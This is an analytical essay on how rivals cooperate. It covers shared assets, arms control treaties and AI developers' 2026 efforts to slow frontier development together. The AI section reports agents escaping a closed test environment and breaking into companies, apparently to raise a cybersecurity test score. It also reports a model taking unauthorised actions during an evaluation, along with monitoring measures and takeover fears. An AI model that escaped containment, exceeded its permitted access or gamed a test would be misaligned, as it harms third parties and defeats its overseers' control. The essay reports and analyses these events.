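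What seems to matter is how much a party would lose by leaving compared with what it would gain. Let *V* be what a party gets from the shared asset, *A* what it could get on its own, and *G* any other benefit of leaving, such as hurting its rival or satisfying its voters. The party stays as long as

*V* − *A* > *G*.

Physical dependence lowers *A*, but this helps little if *V* is small, as at Kaesong. On the space station, *V* was large and *A* was close to zero for both sides in 2022. For CERN's member states, *A* was nearly as large as *V*, because the laboratory could manage without Russia. India's choice depended mostly on *G*, which was small while India could not store the water and grew when its government wanted to punish Pakistan after the Pahalgam attack. The condition must hold for every party that can end the arrangement, so Pakistan's great dependence on the treaty did not protect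 the treaty.

This account is easy to fit to events afterwards, because nobody measured *G* before India suspended the treaty and a large *G* can explain any failure. It does make one testable prediction, that dependence should hold partners together less well as they find substitutes. The space station will be a test. American cargo ships have shown since 2022 that they can raise its orbit, which reduces the need for Russian engines, yet the United States and Russia have extended their agreement. Habit, the difficulty of changing quickly and the wish for a spare crew vehicle may be keeping them together, or the substitutes may not be good enough yet.

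For AI, *A* would be hard to keep low. If the United States and China built a joint laboratory but kept their own developers, each could leave with what it had learned and continue at home. If the laboratory's chips were all in one country, that country could seize them, as North Korea seized the factories. Rivals could split the essential parts, so that one held the chips and the other the power supply, but this would bind them only if the shared laboratory did most of their advanced work, which governments would probably resist most of all. *G* might also be far larger than in any of these cases except the Baruch Plan, because a country might leave in the hope of dominating the world with AI, and no country expected that from leaving a space station.

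### Whether peace came first

Most of these arrangements began when relations were already improving. The Coal and Steel Community followed Germany's defeat. The United States invited Russia to join the space station in 1993, after the Cold War, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills abroad. Kaesong grew out of the first summit between the two Koreas, in 2000. As with river treaties, sharing may therefore get credit for peace that came first and made the sharing possible. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, came as relations were getting worse.

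The Indus treaty is a partial exception, because India and Pakistan had already fought one war and would soon fight another. But they signed it during a relatively calm period, with a powerful mediator and outside funding. The treaty shows that states can share a resource while remaining hostile to each other.

Russia invaded Ukraine while its cosmonauts were living with American astronauts on the International Space Station. India and Pakistan fought repeatedly while the Indus Waters Treaty was in force, and North Korea shelled a South Korean island in 2010 while the Kaesong factories were running. Joint management did not prevent the conflict in any of these cases, although it may have kept the damage from spreading. Even in the worst years, American and Russian engineers talked every day, and for decades Indian and Pakistani commissioners met when their governments would hardly speak.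 Any conflicts that these arrangements did prevent would not appear in the record, so it may understate their value.

The Coal and Steel Community is still the best example of shared control that may have helped cause peace. France and Germany have not fought since, and many historians think the Community made West Germany's recovery acceptable to France. But American protection began at about the same time and has lasted just as long, so historians cannot separate their effects. The two probably worked together, since France could risk sharing control with Germany when its safety did not depend on the arrangement. No outside power could give the United States and China that kind of protection from each other.

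## Histories of agreed limits on weapons

Enemies have several times agreed on how many weapons each may have, but they have seldom pooled the means of making them. A limit requires less trust than joint management, because each side keeps its own forces and can build more if the agreement fails.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large new battleship fleets, although they had just fought on the same side. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The five countries agreed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of capital ships each country could keep to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States had to scrap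 or cancel 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

Japan's planners had wanted a navy 70% as strong as the American one, instead of 60%. They expected to fight the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet later. If each fleet was half the American navy, a Japanese navy at 70% would outnumber the Pacific fleet by 7 to 5, and one at 60% by only 6 to 5. Japan accepted 60% partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific. Japan's chief delegate also thought that American industry would win an unlimited race.

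The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and navies soon competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. This is an example of displacement, in which competition moves to whatever an agreement leaves unlimited. The London Naval Treaty closed the gap in 1930 by extending limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The cruiser race was milder than the battleship race the Washington treaty had stopped, because a cruiser cost far less than a battleship and could not fight one.

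Japan, unhappy with its lower ratio, refused to extend the limits, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* recounts. Officers who opposed the treaties had gained control of the navy, and in 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw. The limits ended in December 1936. The next year Japan secretly began building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, above the old maximum of 35,000.

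Critics of arms control have blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared. Henry Stimson, who had helped negotiate the 1930 treaty and became secretary of war in 1940, instead blamed Congress and the president for not building ships, in a reply quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Stimson was defending his own work, but the United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

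The historian Stephen Pelz, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, judged that the failure of the last naval conference, in 1936, began a naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. In 1940 Congress voted to greatly expand the fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, so they had the same reason to fight early as the declining state in Powell's model. The American oil embargo and Japan's war in China probably mattered at least as much.

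### Germ weapons

Nobody could count germ weapons the way they could count warships from a dockside. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons completely but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, about 17 years after the Soviet Union signed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

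The Biological Weapons Convention bans producing microbes of types and in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It does not ban particular microbes or equipment, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Members later spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets.

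The convention surprisingly outlived such a large violation, partly because cheating gained the Soviet Union little. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty, because it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Most other members did not want germ weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty was strong.

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because, like AI, they come from industries with peaceful uses. By 2023, inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. But inspectors are much better at checking declared stockpiles than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013, declared only part of its stockpile and went on using chemical weapons.

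### Missiles seen from space

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. They chose launchers because each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, so both could verify the freeze without sending inspectors into the other's territory.

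The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and satellites could not see the number. Both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target, and each side's warhead total more than doubled during the 1970s. This shift from adding missiles to adding warheads was more dangerous than the race in cruisers because it made striking first more tempting, although submarines at sea would still have survived to retaliate. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 500 silos. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep the other 800.

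Limiting nuclear warheads required inspectors. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, let each side examine a sample of the other's missiles, and both cut their arsenals to about the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads. The Cold War was ending, so they might have made some of these cuts without the treaty.

Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers and keep another 100 launchers undeployed. The cap on undeployed launchers was meant to prevent either country from suddenly expanding its deployed forces beyond the treaty's limits.

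The system weakened over two decades. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START over American support for Ukraine, and both sides then stopped exchanging data.

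Even so, the limits roughly held. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American officials, relying on satellites and other remote methods, saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they suspected that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. Once both countries had planned their forces around the treaty, it could work for a while without inspectors.

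### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep informally to the treaty's main limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

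American officials had two main complaints, both about weapons the treaty did not count. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, as well as new kinds of long-range weapon, and China, which never joined, is rapidly enlarging its arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends the American decision, quoting officials who argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 and that an extension would have bound only the United States. Russia did stop allowing inspections and sharing data, but the American assessments suggest that it was still more or less keeping to the treaty's numerical limits.

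Either country could now expand quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported five days after the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. That would be surprisingly fast, since the federation expected reopening the submarines' disused launch tubes to take months or years.

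Talks have produced little since. By August the two countries were not discussing the subject, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

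On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). It also had no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations (Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026)).

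China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks, which was a small sign of movement. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks him to give up 2,000.

During the Cold War, negotiators mostly kept nuclear arms talks separate from their governments' other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this is still possible. Russia wants better overall relations before it will discuss limits, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

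### Reactors in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to work towards disarmament. It barred all other members from having such weapons. The two superpowers' first draft offered those other members nothing in return. Several countries close to building a bomb objected, and in 1967 the superpowers began adding promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not use this technology to make weapons.

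Stafford and Trager use this treaty as an example of their model, in which a leading state trades technology for a laggard's restraint. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce an ordinary advance, an accident that harms both states or, rarely, a decisive breakthrough. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes an advance, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both states race.

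If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the leader would get further ahead every year until it had nothing to fear from a race and could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and race at once. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

The bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard has to be exactly two advances behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries and risk a race. Higher stakes can help the bargain work. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader has less to fear from a race and will not share its discoveries, whatever the gap.

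The bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as the decisive breakthrough is probably many rounds away or accidents are very damaging. In either case, the laggard gains too little by cheating.

The historical record partly supports Stafford and Trager. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have them. But American alliances also persuaded many countries that they did not need a bomb. The historian Swango denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain, since the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that the other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help.

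Help with civilian nuclear technology has also brought some countries closer to a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which countries that received such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of these studies also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers then began requiring countries to accept non-proliferation agreements before receiving help.

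Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also cheated. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium closely for years, but Israel and the United States would not accept how near its permitted technology had brought it to a bomb, and they bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

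### Which of these conditions AI meets

| Agreement | Could the parties count what they limited? | Did cheating pay quickly? | Did they still want the deal when power shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes, for large ships | No, because ships took years to build | Japan did not |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No, because nuclear weapons still deterred attack | Most did, but the Soviet Union never kept it |
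| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear limits | Launchers by satellite, warheads best with inspectors | No, because the other side could still retaliate | For decades, until China's growth and the war in Ukraine |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | At declared sites | Sometimes, because a few bombs can protect a small state | Most did, but North Korea left |

*Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* warns that even the agreements between the world wars were too varied to offer easy lessons. Still, Japan's exit from the naval treaties shows that being able to count the weapons was not enough to make an agreement last, and the Biological Weapons Convention survived even though its members could not count each other's weapons.

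Inspectors could count AI chips, as they could battleships, but AI capability would be as hard to count as germ weapons. A limit on chips would push developers to compete over better algorithms instead, much as limits on battleships led to a race in cruisers. That shift would be harder to correct, because negotiators could not simply count algorithms under a later treaty, as they could cruisers.

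The speed at which cheating could bring an advantage may be a greater difficulty. None of these agreements limited anything that could give a great power lasting dominance after a short period of cheating. Even if the United States secretly added 450 warheads to its 1,550, Russia could still destroy the country. A breach of an AI agreement would be as tolerable only if nuclear weapons still protected a country that had fallen behind in AI. Fearon expects that they would, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt it.

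Agreeing on shares would also be hard. Japan came to resent the ratio of 5 to 3 that it accepted in 1922. The United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so China would have to accept a far worse ratio if both countries froze near their present levels, while equal ceilings might require the United States to shut down much of what it has built. A promise about Pacific bases made the lower ratio acceptable to Japan. Access to American models or chips might make one acceptable to China, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but China would have to let the United States reach the decisive breakthrough first. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had an American guarantee of protection, which China lacks. The bargain also depends on the breakthrough being far away, so it becomes harder to strike as AI improves.

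Enemies have nonetheless found it easier to agree on limits than on joint management. The United States and the Soviet Union never came close to sharing ownership of atomic energy after the Baruch Plan failed, but they agreed on limits in 1972, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Each side kept its own weapons, so there was no common stock for the other to seize. Leaving was also easy, because a country that left lost only its rival's restraint. Japan decided in 1934 to leave the naval limits it had agreed to, because it valued a larger navy more than its rivals' restraint.

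## AI companies' conduct under competition and their 2026 attempt to slow down together

AI companies cannot sign treaties as states can, and before 2026 they promised little restraint, mostly as individual companies acting alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

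Some companies promised restraint under certain conditions and later loosened those promises because of their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It said it might relax them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

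A conditional promise can still be useful, since conditional restraint sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in that game, both players have something to lose if restraint ends. A careless newcomer that had promised nothing could trigger OpenAI's exception without breaking any agreement.

### A breach and a petition

On 4 June 2026, four months after loosening its own promise, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

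On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, apparently to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they got online through a previously unknown software flaw and then used stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Even an honest developer cannot promptly warn its rivals of a breach if it needs days to find out what its own agents have done.

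A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy saved that evening lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

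The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, which was less than the headlines suggested. They did not propose a limit, say when anyone should use the tools, or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later but did not want a pause.

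### The first pauses

Within weeks, two companies slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the breach, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also moving resources to safety. Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents had come to light there in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

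Both companies also changed their practices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI set up monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically stops the work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April.

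These pauses count against the simplest account of the race, in which stopping alone always hurts a developer. But each pause covered only part of a company's training and followed an incident that threatened that company's own security and reputation. The pauses are also weak evidence that restraint spreads from one rival to another, because Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with. Another possible explanation, based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, is that the breach made the companies perceive enough danger for pacing to be worthwhile.

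Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but objected that they were ad hoc. Outsiders could not predict when a company would pause, or check that it had. Both companies chose the length and scope of their pauses and announced when they were over.

### A proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

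His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, including office space, badges and company laptops, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries, with their governments' help, would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing would not mean halting training.

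The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Within a day of the essay's publication, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed with it. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too.

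The leaders had agreed that development should slow, but nobody had said by how much, from what date, or what would happen to a company that did not slow down. The first step, admitting evaluators to their offices, was also the easiest for the companies to take, because they could still develop at full speed.

### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying US subscribers and treat the public exchange of 12 September as the main act of coordination.

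The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms usually break it by fixing prices, but an agreement to hold back improvements also deprives customers of the benefits of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

A good motive is not enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete for work on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, reasoning that Congress, not the competitors, must decide whether competition in a trade is too dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

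The law forbids agreements but not similar behaviour, so a company may slow down by itself, even in response to a rival's slowdown. Rivals may also jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to this. The companies could therefore argue that on 12 September each stated its own opinion and promised the others nothing. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult while new models keep appearing.

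More effective agreements between the companies carry more legal risk. Non-binding public statements are fairly safe, but a joint limit with inspections and penalties for exceeding it would be unmistakable evidence of an agreement, and a company that loses a private antitrust suit pays triple damages. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. That is true of evaluators and published data, but much less clearly true of a shared limit.

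The companies needed permission from an administration that did not share their worries. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". The White House later softened its position with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman says the developers agreed in the accord to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord cannot have settled the question of limits, because Altman was still hoping in November that the field would agree on some.

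### What to measure and where to stop

The companies still slowed down separately after the lawsuit. On the weekend after the filing, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a closed test environment, and the company paused training for a second time. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted this delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses.

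Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. This delay interrupts the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of more than 60 days.

The talks about a joint limit began with a way of measuring progress. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge body of writing and code. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

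In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on private code kept out of training. The loss had fallen from about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) to about 0.76 (2.1) by the time the models began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone could be a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. He left both the limit and the milestone for the industry to settle.

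Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects some of his figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capability:

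| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Navies similarly turned to cruisers when the naval treaties limited battleships. OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed reinforcement learning for some of their agents' behaviour in July, which is some evidence for his worry.

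The two companies' figures are also not comparable, because each tests its models on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 7.6. If one company divides the line into 10 tokens and the other into 13, the first reports a loss of 0.76 per token and the second 0.58. If the limit were between those figures, only the second company would seem to have crossed it. Scoring models per character on a common test text would remove this problem, but developers would have to keep the text out of their training data and let someone check that they had.

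Anthropic prefers to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It intends to share such data with OpenAI and others. The companies also differ on what to limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and its president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, contrasts this with Amodei's essay of the same day, which is more concerned with how fast AI advances. A developer could eventually reach any level of capability under a cap on speed, and could advance as fast as it liked towards a cap on capability.

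By 8 December the two companies were sharing data but still disagreed on how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Pachocki told an interviewer that week that "we must establish a stopping point", but no developer had agreed to one. The companies did reciprocate in disclosing information. Pachocki admitted that his figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

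Checking each other's claims will be harder. In November the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access that Anthropic had given it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Coe and Vaynman's remedy for this trade-off, a trusted third party, partly worked here. METR saw the evidence and could say how far its conclusions rested on what Anthropic had removed, but OpenAI and Google had to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither of OpenAI's November essays proposed any outside check.

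### Whether development slowed

OpenAI kept releasing new models. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about two weeks after the news of the company's first pause. A few days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's warning that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 before the end of November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

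The U.S. government caused the longest known release delays that summer. It had Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These orders governed who could use finished models, not how fast companies trained new ones, but they show that the government could hold back a product when a company would not have chosen to.

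OpenAI's pretraining loss figures suggest that progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change comes partly from the way OpenAI measured the loss, and the company admits that it tested the models on a small amount of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

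This doesn't prove that the pauses had no effect. A two-week stop at the new rate would change the loss by only 0.006, too little to see in a handful of models. A pause in training delays products due months later, so Anthropic's delay in starting pretraining, from November to January, cannot have affected any release in 2026. Short pauses also matter more when progress is fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss falls as much in six weeks as it used to in ten months.

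The pauses were still short compared with what their supporters think necessary. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are necessary and would pause AI research as soon as possible.

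### Self-interest and the case for acting alone

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect their position. Requirements for audits, embedded evaluators and waiting periods cost a rich company little and might keep newcomers out. A shared limit could also protect a leader that is about to lose its lead. Trump also questioned why the industry's leaders would ask for regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI had commercial reasons to look careful, as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, while OpenAI put off its sale for the year, citing its work on safety.

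O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. He suspects that some people look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the warnings were true. His testimony is better evidence about employees than about companies, which can profit from a sincere employee's fears. The details of the proposals are better evidence of the companies' motives. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. But an incumbent could accept both terms and still benefit if compliance is expensive.

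Other critics say that the companies do not need anyone's permission to slow down. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, wrote that the leading developers could in theory do so at any time. The companies answer that one that slows alone falls behind less careful rivals, at home and in China, and loses its influence over how others build AI. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. The quick spread of embedded evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI is a small example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to race in order to lead, which makes others race as well, and that this is not worthwhile if even the leader's standards are too low.

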